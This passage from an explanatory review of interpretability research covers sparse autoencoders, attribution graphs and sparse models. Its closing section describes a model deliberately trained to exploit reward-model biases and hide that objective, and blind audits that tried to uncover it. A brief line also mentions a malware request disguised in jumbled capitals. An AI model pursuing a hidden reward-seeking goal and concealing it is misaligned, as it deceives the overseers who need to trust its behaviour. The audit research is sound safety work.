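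This result is less damaging than it looks, because the 0.8 limit still lets a feature learn a lot. Suppose *r* is a feature's random starting direction and *t* is a useful direction at right angles to it, both with length 1. The feature can move to 0.8*r* + 0.6*t*, which also has length 1 and satisfies the limit. Its cosine similarity with *t* is then 0.6, whereas two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

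The completely frozen directions are a better test, and their results were mixed. They explained only 58% of the variance. They also did worse than the ordinary SAE at changing one fact about a subject without changing others, scoring 0.57 to 0.62 compared with 0.72 to 0.74. But in at least one setting they matched the ordinary SAE at detecting a known concept with a single feature. With more than 70,000 features to choose from, one will often fit by chance. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of the tests and don't reject SAEs.

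### What SAEBench measures

Many of these scores come from SAEBench (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), the standard set of tests for comparing SAEs. It includes reconstruction, but its other tests try to measure whether the features themselves are any good. Chanin audited most of them by repeating each test with different seeds, following scores during training, and using artificial activations whose true features he knew:

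| Test | What it asks | Result of the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | Can a few features detect a known concept? | The version with 113 datasets is the most reliable test |
| Automated interpretability | Does a feature's label predict when it is active? | Little noise; no check against true features |
| RAVEL | Can features change one fact about a subject and leave others alone? | Little noise in one of its scores; no check against true features |
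| Spurious correlation removal | Does ablating features remove a bias deliberately built into a classifier? | Fails; a perfect dictionary scored below 11 of 35 trained SAEs |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Does ablating one class's features affect only that class? | Fails; some scores fall as the SAE trains |
| Absorption | Does a concept's main feature miss cases it should cover? | Not audited |
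| Unlearning | Can ablation remove knowledge of one subject only? | Not audited |

Even the better tests don't reliably rank similar SAEs. Chanin trained four slightly different Matryoshka SAEs from three seeds each. Only seven of 34 scores reliably distinguished the four designs, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several others, the best design was different for each seed. Many published claims that one design beats another may therefore reflect noise, particularly if they rest on a single run. In the probing study by Kantamneni and colleagues, which covered eight designs released between 2023 and 2024, newer designs did slightly better, but the trend wasn't statistically significant.

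Reconstruction is easier to measure, but it can't show whether an SAE has found the right features. In the "lion" example, both dictionaries reconstruct the activations perfectly, but only one has the right features. Korznikov and colleagues found the same problem on a larger scale. They built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and some far more common than others. All four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but the top-*k* SAE recovered 43% of the true directions and the other three recovered only 7% to 9%. The SAEs found mostly the common features, because a rare feature adds little to the average error. The directions were unusually crowded, so the percentages may not carry over to language models.

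The choice of training data can move interpretability and reconstruction scores in opposite directions. When Ghosh and colleagues trained on activations chosen to be far apart instead of sampled at random, interpretability scores rose in 79% of comparisons, but reconstruction tended to get worse.

### Relying on a feature in late 2026

SAEs are still a reasonable way to look for concepts in a model nobody understands yet. For a concept someone can already describe, a probe or a prompt is usually the better first choice. A paper that treats one SAE feature as a real part of the model should show that the feature reappears when the SAE is trained with another seed, that its label holds on unfamiliar text, and that changing it has a larger effect than changing a random direction.

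Researchers can also train several SAEs and use them to build a more stable one. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the distinct features from several runs, kept those most likely to reappear, and used them as the starting point for a new SAE. After brief training, the new SAE reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary one.

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small language model on children's stories and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer to be active at once. The neurons were mostly easy to interpret, so the researchers could check whether an SAE recovered them. An SAE with the right number of features and the right sparsity learned directions with an average cosine similarity of only 0.465 to the neurons' output directions. A transcoder, which learns to imitate the layer instead of reconstructing its activations, reached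 0.709. However, it had the advantage of sharing the layer's structure, which the MLP layers in ordinary models don't have.

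## Tracing circuits through features

The circuits that researchers found by patching consist of attention heads and MLP layers, many of which do several unrelated jobs. SAEs offer smaller parts with clearer meanings, but a dictionary of features doesn't show how a model computes one feature from another. In 2024, researchers began to combine the two approaches by using features as the nodes of a circuit.

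### Features as nodes

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) uses attribution patching, the gradient-based estimate of a patch's effect, to score how much each SAE feature affects a chosen output. It scores the effect of one feature on a later one in the same way, and these scores become the edges of the circuit. In early layers, averaging gradients at several points between the original and patched activations worked better than using a single gradient.

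The paper's best-known experiment removes a shortcut from a classifier. Suppose someone trains a probe to tell professors from nurses, using biographies in which every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman. The probe can get every training example right by detecting gender. Marks and colleagues found the features that such a probe relied on and ablated those related to gender, which reduced its gender bias. They chose those features by reading the text that activated them, so they didn't need biographies of male nurses.

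Nanda, in *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers v2*, saw this classifier experiment as the start of a real-world use for SAEs. The long-term hope is to distinguish a system that tells the truth from one that behaves identically but says what people want to hear. SAEBench's test of removing a classifier's bias grew out of this experiment. The test is unreliable, but its faults don't invalidate the original result. The classifier experiment is the part to read, since the gradient calculations are difficult.

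### Why replace the MLP layer?

A gradient describes the effect of a small change for one particular input. It would be more general to read how one feature influences another from the weights, but MLP layers make this difficult. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(*a* + *b* − 3), where *a* and *b* are the strengths of two features. If both are 2, the neuron's value is 1, and removing either feature reduces it to 0, so each seems to account for the whole output. A real layer has thousands of neurons, most of which respond to many features, so no fixed number describes how strongly one feature affects another.

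*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gets around this by replacing the layer with a transcoder, which learns to produce the layer's output from its input, *x*:

MLP(*x*) ≈ *c* + Σ *f*ᵢ *d*ᵢ, where *f*ᵢ = ReLU(*e*ᵢ · *x* + *b*ᵢ)

A feature *j* in a later layer reads the residual stream, which is a sum that includes *f*ᵢ *d*ᵢ. The direct contribution of feature *i* to feature *j* at the same token is therefore

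*f*ᵢ × (*d*ᵢ · *e*ⱼ)

The second factor, the dot product of *d*ᵢ and *e*ⱼ, is the same for every input. If *d*ᵢ is (1, 0, 2) and *e*ⱼ is (0.5, 1, 1), their dot product is 2.5, so the earlier feature contributes 5 when its strength is 2 and 10 when its strength is 4. The contributions add up, and the later feature becomes active if the total is high enough. This threshold inside each feature is the only nonlinear step left.

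Dunefsky and colleagues hoped to read whole circuits from these fixed weights, but many pairs of features with a large dot product were never active together in real text. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, found the same problem, which they call interference. They could filter out much of it by multiplying each weight by a measure of how often the two features are active together. But this also hides the connection when one feature always suppresses another, because the two are never active together. Most later work instead traces circuits on one prompt at a time.

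### Features that span layers

Models often repeat a feature from layer to layer, partly because the vectors in the residual stream tend to get longer, so a model has to amplify old information to keep it readable. As a result, dictionaries trained on separate layers contain the same concept many times. Anthropic researchers introduced *crosscoders* in 2024 to reduce this duplication. A crosscoder learns one dictionary for several layers, and each feature has its own direction in each layer. It can also learn a shared dictionary for two models, which helps researchers see what fine-tuning changed.

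A *cross-layer transcoder*, or CLT, applies the same idea to computation. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the outputs of that layer's MLP and all later MLPs. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, while the CLT needed only features in the first layer. Shorter chains are easier to follow, but the separate transcoders also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other. If the model does work that way, the CLT's account is wrong.

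### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph covers one prompt and one next token. Ameisen and colleagues build it as follows:

1. Train a CLT to imitate all the MLP layers. The largest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, had 30 million features, with about 235 active on each token.
2. Put the CLT in place of the MLP layers to make a *replacement model*.
3. Run the original model on the prompt. Freeze its attention patterns and the scaling factors from layer normalisation, and use both in the replacement.
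4. Add an *error node* wherever the CLT's output differs from the real MLP layer's output, to supply the missing amount.
5. Draw an edge from each input token, active feature and error node to everything it directly affects. The edge's weight is the amount it contributes, either through the stream or through the frozen attention heads.
6. Prune the nodes and edges that matter least to the output.
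7. Label the remaining features and group those that play the same role.
8. Change some of the features in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

Step 2 alone is a demanding test. On text where an 18-layer research model predicted the right token with less than 80% confidence, the best replacement agreed with it about half the time. After steps 3 and 4 the agreement is exact, but only because the error nodes make up the remaining differences. Step 8 matters because this exact agreement doesn't show that the replacement works the way the model does.

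A small example shows how pruning works. Suppose an output token receives 3 from feature P and −1 from feature Q. P receives 2 from an input token and 2 from an error node, while Q receives everything from the input token. The algorithm ignores the signs and converts each node's inputs to shares, so P gets 75% of the output and Q gets 25%. It then multiplies the shares along each path:

influence of the input token = 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.625

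influence of the error node = 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375

If the matrix *A* holds the shares for a full graph, the total influence along paths of every length is *A* + *A*² + *A*³ + …, which equals (*I* − *A*)⁻¹ − *I*. Keeping the nodes that carry about 80% of the influence typically leaves 10% of the nodes and 0.2% of the edges. The shares have no signs, so a feature that works against the answer counts as much as one that supports it.

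The 0.625 in the example is the *replacement score*, the share of influence that comes from the prompt and not from errors. The 18-layer model completes "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone". For this prompt, the score was 0.61 with a CLT and 0.37 with separate transcoders.

Grouping features depends on human judgement. When the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", three features respond to "Digital" in different contexts. The researchers combine them into one *supernode* because only the word's first letter, D, matters here. They tried several automatic grouping methods, but none covered every case they needed.

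### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used these graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their introductory example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model might work out that the state is Texas and then recall its capital, or it might have memorised the answer from similar sentences.

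In the graph, the "Dallas" features activate the "Texas" features. The word "capital" activates features that promote the name of a capital. These two paths meet at a group of features that promote "Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut that skips the "Texas" step, so the model seems to use both routes at once.

The researchers labelled and grouped the features, then tested the graph on the original model. Inhibiting the "Dallas" group weakened "Texas" but barely affected the features for saying a capital, and the model gave the capitals of other states. Inhibiting the "capital" group weakened the features for saying a capital but barely affected "Texas". Inhibiting the features for saying a capital led the model to give answers that weren't capitals.

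In the most convincing test, they ran the same prompt with "Oakland" instead of "Dallas" and noted which features represented California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones. The model answered "Sacramento". If it had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, this swap shouldn't have produced California's capital.

The weakening of "Texas" is less informative than a change in the model's final answer. Edges are direct effects measured with attention frozen, and the experiments keep attention frozen too, so reducing one feature is nearly certain to reduce the features it feeds directly, but not to change the answer. The researchers often had to set features to negative multiples of their normal values because setting them to zero had too little effect. They suspect that the features they found capture only part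 of each mechanism.

### A rhyme and a sum

In the poetry example, researchers gave Claude the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph traced the rhyme back to the line break before the second line, where features for the sound of "it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". The researchers had expected the model to look for a rhyme when it reached the last word.

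The researchers then suppressed both words and activated a feature for "green". This changed the probability of the final word only when they did it at the line break, which is good evidence that the model had a candidate rhyme available before it started the line. But they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The CLT may have missed them in the rest, or the model may not always plan.

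Researchers can check features much more thoroughly on addition, because there are only 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Ameisen and colleagues ran Claude 3.5 Haiku on all of them and recorded which ones activated each feature. For 36 + 59, they found two main kinds of calculation running in parallel. One estimates that the answer is around 92, and the other works out that it ends in 5 because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. The model combines these results to get 95.

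The second calculation needs a feature for the combination "6 and 9", for a reason that applies to any neuron or transcoder feature. Such a feature adds a contribution from each number, *g*(*x*) + *h*(*y*), and becomes active above a threshold. Suppose it is active on 1 + 4 and on 2 + 3. These two totals contain the same four contributions as the totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4:

[*g*(1) + *h*(4)] + [*g*(2) + *h*(3)] = [*g*(1) + *h*(3)] + [*g*(2) + *h*(4)]

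At least one of the pairs on the right must therefore also exceed the threshold, even though neither adds up to 5. So no feature can detect a sum of 5 in one step, and the model needs an intermediate layer of features that act like entries in a lookup table.

When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 for the last digit and kept its estimate of the sum's size. By the same logic, suppressing the features for 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The model does seem to calculate the last digit and the size separately, though the exact result of an intervention is harder to predict than the first case suggests.

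The full record also showed that some labels were wrong. Based on ordinary text, the researchers had thought the "6 and 9" feature represented any sum ending in 5. Nobody can run every possible harmful request through a model, so a similar mistake about a refusal feature would be much harder to catch.

### What the graphs miss

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are among the successes, and even for these the graphs explain only a small part of what the model does.

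The largest gap in a graph is that it includes what an attention head copies but not why the head attends where it does. On text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches "Aunt" again, the graph traces the prediction "Sally" to the earlier "Sally". It leaves out the match between the two "Aunts", which the 2021 work on induction heads had already explained. Similarly, when Claude answers a multiple-choice question by choosing "B", the option saying that the Second World War ended in 1945, the graph leads back to the letter B in the list of options but doesn't show how the model identified that option as correct.

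Ameisen and colleagues proposed splitting each attention score between pairs of features, one at each position. The score is *x*(*i*)ᵀ(*Q*ᵀ*K*)*x*(*j*), so a feature of strength *f* and direction *d* at position *i* and one of strength *f*′ and direction *d*′ at position *j* contribute

*f* *f*′ (*d*ᵀ*Q*ᵀ*K* *d*′)

If 200 features are active at each position, one head has 40,000 feature pairs for a single pair of tokens. Kamath and colleagues worked on attention attribution later in 2025. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) still freeze attention in their software and list attention attribution as an important next step.

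Error nodes also limit tracing, because nothing leads into them. In one test, a user hid a request for malware behind jumbled capital letters and Claude refused. Almost every node on the jumbled words was an error node, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from.

Graphs also show only active features, but sometimes it matters that a feature is inactive. For example, Claude has features for being unable to answer, and features for familiar people suppress them. To find these features, the researchers had to compare a question about Michael Jordan with one about an invented "Michael Batkin".

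Features can also be too narrow. Twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during" had no active feature in common, although many features promote that word. The features that explain one prompt may therefore overlap little with those that explain another.

### How faithful are they?

Ameisen and colleagues tested their graphs more broadly by ablating every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measuring the effect on later features. The ranking by measured effect correlated at 0.72 with the ranking by influence in the graph. They also made the same small changes in the replacement model and the original model. One layer later, the two models' responses pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew with every layer. The graphs are therefore fairly good for identifying which features matter, but poor for predicting the exact effect of a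 change many layers later.

Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, found one source of such errors in top-*k* SAEs, where a small change in the features' scores can alter which ones make the cut. Suppose *k* is 2 and an intervention lowers feature B's score slightly:

| Feature | Score before | Score after | True strength before | True strength after | Standard graph's prediction |
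|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 3 | 2.8 | 3 | 0 | 2.8 |
| C | 2.9 | 2.9 | 0 | 2.9 | 0 |

The graph treats the set of active features as fixed, so it doesn't show B turning off or C turning on. In five public pairs of SAEs for small Pythia models, removing one feature changed which features were active in the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. Reducing a feature by a tenth did so in 19% to 25%.

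Li's solution, the *margin graph*, adds the predicted changes to all the scores and then selects the top *k* again. In one pair of SAEs, this reduced the typical error in the predicted features from 0.739 to 0.121, where 1 is no better than predicting no change. But it made predictions of the model's output less accurate on a test of subject–verb agreement. When Li converted the newly active and inactive features back into an activation, they produced a larger change than the model had made, so some of the jumps seem to come from the SAE's selection rule.

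The study used SAEs in models with at most 160 million parameters, so its figures don't carry over directly to Anthropic's CLTs. Rerunning the model was also faster than using the margin graph for the numbers of interventions Li timed, and it is still the best way to find out what removing one feature does.

### Software and automatic labels

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a public library for making these graphs and an interactive viewer on Neuronpedia. The library, *circuit-tracer*, works with open models that already have transcoders and can also change features to test a graph. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* applies the method to a mechanism that researchers already understood, which is also a sensible choice for a first project.

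Training a CLT takes far more effort. Draye and colleagues trained one for Llama 3.2 1B, with 65,536 features in each of its 16 layers, in 17 hours on eight H100 GPUs. Storing the activations would have taken about 20 terabytes, but they compressed them to about 4. Ameisen and colleagues expect simpler alternatives, such as separate transcoders or even plain neurons, to give useful results too.

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automated the grouping and labelling. For each node, the method measures which input tokens drive it and which output tokens it promotes. It groups two nodes only if they are similar in both respects. To combine the two similarities, it sets negative values to zero and takes the harmonic mean. Two neurons with an input similarity of 0.9 but opposite effects on the output therefore score 0 and go in separate groups. Language models then label each group and test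 the labels, much as OpenAI did for GPT-2's neurons.

They tested this on the state-capitals task in Llama 3.1 8B, with neurons as nodes, and recovered the route from city to state to capital. For eight groups from this task, automatic descriptions of the inputs were about as accurate as human ones (an average correlation of 0.77 against 0.78), and automatic descriptions of the outputs were more accurate (0.81 against 0.65). The comparison may favour the automatic descriptions, since a language model also does the scoring. People still choose the number of groups.

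*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) builds graphs that trace a probe's score instead of the next-token prediction. If a report quotes a toxic message and the model predicts the harmless word "removed", a next-token graph may leave out how the model recognised the toxicity. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating features that appeared only in the toxicity probe's graph lowered the probe's score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the predicted token. Ablating features found only in the next-token graph changed the token every time and left the score almost the same.

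The separation between recognising a concept and choosing a word didn't always hold as cleanly as the paper presents it. For truthfulness in Llama 3.2 1B, removing the features specific to the probe's graph left its score at 0.11. The method is still useful because it can suggest why a probe works on a particular prompt.

The Dallas example is the best case study to read first because it covers the whole method in a few pages. The addition study should come next, followed by the poem. Before making their own graph, readers should look at the multiple-choice example in the limitations section of *Circuit Tracing*, which shows how a tidy graph can leave out the step that matters. The appendices on training are only for people who plan to build a CLT.

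## Making the weights sparse or splitting them into parts

SAEs, transcoders and attribution graphs all depend on a second network that imitates the model, and the second network's faults can end up in the explanation. Some researchers instead train a language model whose parts are easier to understand. Others split an existing model's weights into simpler pieces.

### An early warning

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the nonlinear function in each MLP layer with one that makes neurons compete:

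SoLU(*x*) = *x* × softmax(*x*)

Suppose a layer has four neurons. A feature with its own neuron might produce (4, 0, 0, 0), and a feature spread over all four might produce (2, 2, 2, 2). Both vectors have length 4. SoLU turns the first into about (3.8, 0, 0, 0) and the second into (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which has length 1. This difference should push features to line up with neurons during training.

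SoLU alone seemed to make neurons much easier to interpret, but the models performed only as well as ordinary ones 30% to 50% smaller. Adding layer normalisation after SoLU restored performance. The researchers then judged neurons from both kinds of model, spending a minute or two on each neuron without knowing which kind it came from. In models with up to 40 layers, the share with a plausible meaning rose from about 35% to 60%. In a 64-layer model with about 50 billion parameters, it rose only from 33% to 42%.

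Layer normalisation enlarges small vectors, so it can restore the spread-out features that SoLU shrank. One neuron seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right", but after normalisation its weak activations included far more unrelated text. Elhage and colleagues suspected that SoLU made some features clearer and hid others. They later lost confidence in their measure because it was based only on the text that activated a neuron most strongly. The sections on layer normalisation and the note about the measure are still worth reading.

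### Training with almost every weight at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, keeping fewer as training went on. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron can read from and write to only a few entries of the residual stream, which makes the model less likely to spread a concept over many entries.

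The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens, and searched for the smallest circuit that could do each one:

1. Give every node an on/off switch. A node is a neuron, a single channel in an attention head, or a place where a layer reads or writes one entry of the residual stream.
2. Hold each switched-off node at its average activation on the training data.
3. Train the switches to use as few nodes as possible while reaching a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to about 86% probability on the right answer.
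4. Count the nonzero weights that connect the remaining nodes. These are the circuit's edges.

The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model (one with nearly all its weights nonzero) that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit's nodes badly damaged performance on the task, so those nodes were necessary for it.

### How the model closes a quotation mark

In one task, the model has to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The whole circuit has 12 nodes and nine edges, and it works in three steps:

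1. In the first MLP layer, two neurons respond to the opening mark. One is positive for both kinds of mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. An attention head in layer 10 uses the first signal as its key. The last token always supplies a positive query, so the head attends to the opening mark.
3. The head copies the second signal to the last token. A positive value raises the logit of a double mark, and a negative value raises the logit of a single one.

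For example, if the second signal is −2 at the opening quotation mark and the head gives that position 90% of its attention, the head copies −1.8 and the model closes with a single quote.

The two neurons and two attention channels at the centre of this circuit have 41 edges to the rest of the model, but the task uses only nine of them. Some of the circuit's nodes also respond to other things in ordinary code. The account is therefore complete for this task, but it doesn't cover everything the circuit's parts do.

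A second circuit provides stronger evidence because it predicted a mistake. To decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, the model averages an "opening bracket" signal over all the text so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough. With made-up lengths, the averages might be:

| List | Opening brackets | Tokens so far | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short and flat | 1 | 10 | 0.10 |
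| Short and nested | 2 | 10 | 0.20 |
| Long and nested | 2 | 40 | 0.05 |

This circuit's estimate of nesting depth is lower for the long nested list than for the short flat one, so the model should close the nested list with too few brackets. The full model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. Dense models may count brackets in a similar way, though the shared mistake doesn't prove that they use the same circuit.

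Gao and colleagues chose to explain circuits that looked simple, and spent about a day on each. Even so, their account of the bracket circuit leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons. The quotation-mark circuit, the bracket mistake and the limitations are the parts to read closely.

### The cost, and a bridge to dense models

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the best models. The researchers also had trouble keeping the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

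They therefore tried to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the sparse model together with *bridges*, small networks that translate activations between the two models before every attention and MLP layer. They also ran hybrids that switched from one model to the other partway through the layers, and trained the hybrids' predictions to be close to the dense model's.

In the test, the researchers gave the dense model a string that opened with a double quotation mark. They changed the sparse model's signal for the quote type and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. A similar test on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. These results, which the researchers call preliminary, show that the translated directions can steer the dense model, but not that it computes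 the answer in the same way as the sparse model.

A follow-up paper, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in these models can be interpreted individually, a far larger fraction than in dense models.

### Limiting the active neurons

The *Sparse Transformer*, the model trained on children's stories that served as a test for SAEs and transcoders, limits the number of active neurons instead of the number of nonzero weights. Korznikov and colleagues tested automatic labels for 100 of its neurons. The labels correctly predicted whether a neuron was active in 86.6% of cases, compared with 60.5% for a dense model with the same loss and 50% for guessing. A dense model with equally wide layers scored 66.7%, so most of the gain came from sparsity rather than width.

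The circuits were small too. On the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 neurons were enough to give "eat" 95% of its normal probability. For 14 of 15 other prompts, 50 or fewer neurons were enough to reach the same level, and the median was 12.

They also trained 35 models with different widths and limits, and fitted a formula for the loss:

loss ≈ 1.70 × *M*^(−0.038) × *K*^(−0.015)

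Here *M* is the width of the MLP layer relative to the residual stream and *K* is the number of active neurons. By this formula, *K* can fall from 64 to 8 with no loss of performance if the layer becomes about 2.3 times wider. That is much less overhead than weight sparsity seems to require, but the formula comes from five-layer models trained on very simple text.

In another experiment, they trained a dense layer with 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse layers. Each dense neuron combined about 150 sparse ones. One mixed neurons for body parts, time expressions and two other unrelated patterns. So compressing a wide sparse layer into a narrow dense one produces polysemantic neurons. The experiment doesn't show that ordinary models are compressed versions of sparse ones, and people who think ordinary neurons are already readable would dispute that they are.

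### Writing the weights as a sum

Parameter decomposition works on a model that someone has already trained. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, treat all of a network's weights as one long vector, θ, and look for components that add up to it:

θ ≈ *P*₁ + *P*₂ + … + *P*ₙ

The components are meant to be faithful, minimal and simple. Faithful components add up to the original weights. Minimality means the network needs only a few of them on any one input, which rules out treating each neuron as a component. Simplicity means each component does as little as possible, which rules out treating the whole network as one component.

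A small version of the network from *Toy Models* stores three features in two dimensions and computes ReLU(*W*ᵀ*Wx*), where the columns of *W* are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0). A good decomposition splits *W* into three matrices, A, B and C, each of which keeps a different column of *W* and has zeros elsewhere.

| Weights used | Output for feature 1 | Output for feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A + B + C | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
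| A only | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| B only | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |

Each feature needs only its own component, although features 1 and 3 share a dimension.

To find such components, the method, called APD, repeats three steps:

1. Run the network and use gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output.
2. Add up only the components with the largest effects, and run the network with those weights alone.
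3. Adjust the components to reduce three losses: the gap between their sum and θ, the gap between the two outputs, and a penalty on the active components for using many directions or layers.

Braun and colleagues tested APD on three toy networks whose correct components they knew. With small errors, APD recovered individual features in superposition, separate functions in a network that computed more functions than it had neurons, and functions spread over several layers. Every component is as large as the whole network, so the method is far too computationally demanding for language models. Most readers need only the introduction and the first toy network.

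*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, which Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey published later in 2025, made the idea more practical. It uses much smaller pieces and trains a function to predict which of them matter on each input, instead of keeping a fixed number, as *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) explains. Each piece belongs to one weight matrix and has rank one, like a ROME edit, so it reads along one direction and writes along another.

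### A whole language model in 10,000 pieces

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied a new version, VPD, to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. For every piece at every token, a second network predicts an importance *g* between 0 and 1. Training then multiplies the piece by a number *m*, where

*g* ≤ *m* ≤ 1

and penalises any change in the model's predictions. A piece with an importance of 0 should be removable, partly or completely, in any combination with other unimportant pieces. The 2025 version chose *m* at random, whereas VPD also searches for the values that do the most damage.

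Testing different combinations of pieces matters because pieces can cancel each other out. Suppose one piece adds 5 to a logit and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so both would seem unnecessary if we always removed them together. Removing only one changes the logit by 5, which shows that the piece matters.

The decomposition used about 10,000 pieces, of which 205 were important at a typical token. Allowing more pieces hardly changed the number in use, whereas transcoders kept splitting their features. The decomposition also exposed structure that is hard to see in individual attention heads. One query piece and one key piece together made several heads attend to recent tokens, which earlier papers usually attributed to a single previous-token head.

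The reconstruction is less impressive. With random values of *m*, the model's loss rose from 2.71 to 2.84, a level it had reached after 27% of its training. A 160-step search for damaging values ruined the predictions. VPD balanced accuracy and sparsity better than transcoders when each used its usual training objective, but not when the objectives matched.

The most useful example for readers of other circuit papers is "The princess lost her crown", where the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". With only six pieces, the probability was 0.895, but it fell below 0.0005 when the researchers switched some of the other pieces back on in the most damaging combination. The high probability therefore didn't show that those six pieces explain the prediction. A search that took such combinations into account kept 150 pieces. Gao and colleagues tested their circuits by fixing everything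 outside them at its average value, and acknowledge that full confidence would need a stricter test, such as a form of causal scrubbing.

Bushnaq and colleagues also edited the model by hand, changing the output of one piece so that the model would finish emoticons with "o", as in a surprised face. The edit worked, but fine-tuning on 947 examples produced the same behavior with fewer side effects, even though the researchers had picked a task that suited their method. Readers can skip the long list of the pieces involved in closing brackets and concentrate on the method, the princess example and the discussion of how much robustness an explanation needs.

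### Choosing between them

| Approach | What is sparse | What needs training | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-sparse transformers | Weights, with about 1 in 1,000 nonzero | A new language model, plus bridges to explain an existing one | Tens of millions of nonzero weights |
| Sparse Transformer | Active neurons, 8 of 8,192 per layer | A new language model | Five layers, trained on children's stories |
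| Parameter decomposition | Pieces in use, about 205 of 10,000 per token | The pieces and the network that predicts their importance | 67 million parameters |

The weight-sparse models are a good starting point for practising reading a complete circuit, since their weights and pruned circuits are public. The Sparse Transformer is more useful for checking a new method, because its neurons provide a known answer to compare against. Parameter decomposition is the best candidate for explaining models that people already use, because it leaves the original model unchanged. However, the largest model it has handled is about half the size of GPT-2 Small.

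## Using interpretability on safety questions

Companies already sell language models that are too large for anyone to reverse-engineer completely, so safety researchers ask whether a partial explanation can still answer practical questions, such as why a model misbehaves or whether it is hiding something. The answers are hard to check because nobody knows for certain what an ordinary model is hiding. One workaround is to plant a problem in a model and ask people who haven't been told about it to find it.

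### An audit with a known answer

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to do whatever it believed reward models score highly. Reward models are networks that rate a chatbot's answers during training, and they can have biases that no human shares. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe the training in two stages:

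1. The model read synthetic documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. For example, they like chocolate in recipes and dislike advice to see a doctor.
2. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal why.

The other five biases tested whether the model had learned more than 47 habits. It acted on these five too, which a model that had learned only the 47 would not be expected to do.

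Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three that had its weights and training data found the objective. The fourth could only send it prompts, and failed. The successful teams combined SAEs with searches of the training data and attempts to trick the model into revealing the objective, so their success doesn't show how much the SAEs contributed.

Later work suggests that the SAE in this audit had an unusual advantage, because its training data included the synthetic documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a follow-up in which AI agents could audit the model with an SAE trained on those documents but failed with one that wasn't. The SAE may have worked partly as a complicated way to search for incriminating text.

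In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model using Llama 3.3 70B and tried an ordinary public SAE on it. One of the 20 most active features responded when the model applied a bias, such as writing a number with needless decimal places, and also responded to the synthetic documents. But in the original Llama, the same feature responded mainly to chemistry and other technical text, so its usual label would not have revealed the secret. The researchers didn't test whether an auditor would have noticed the feature.

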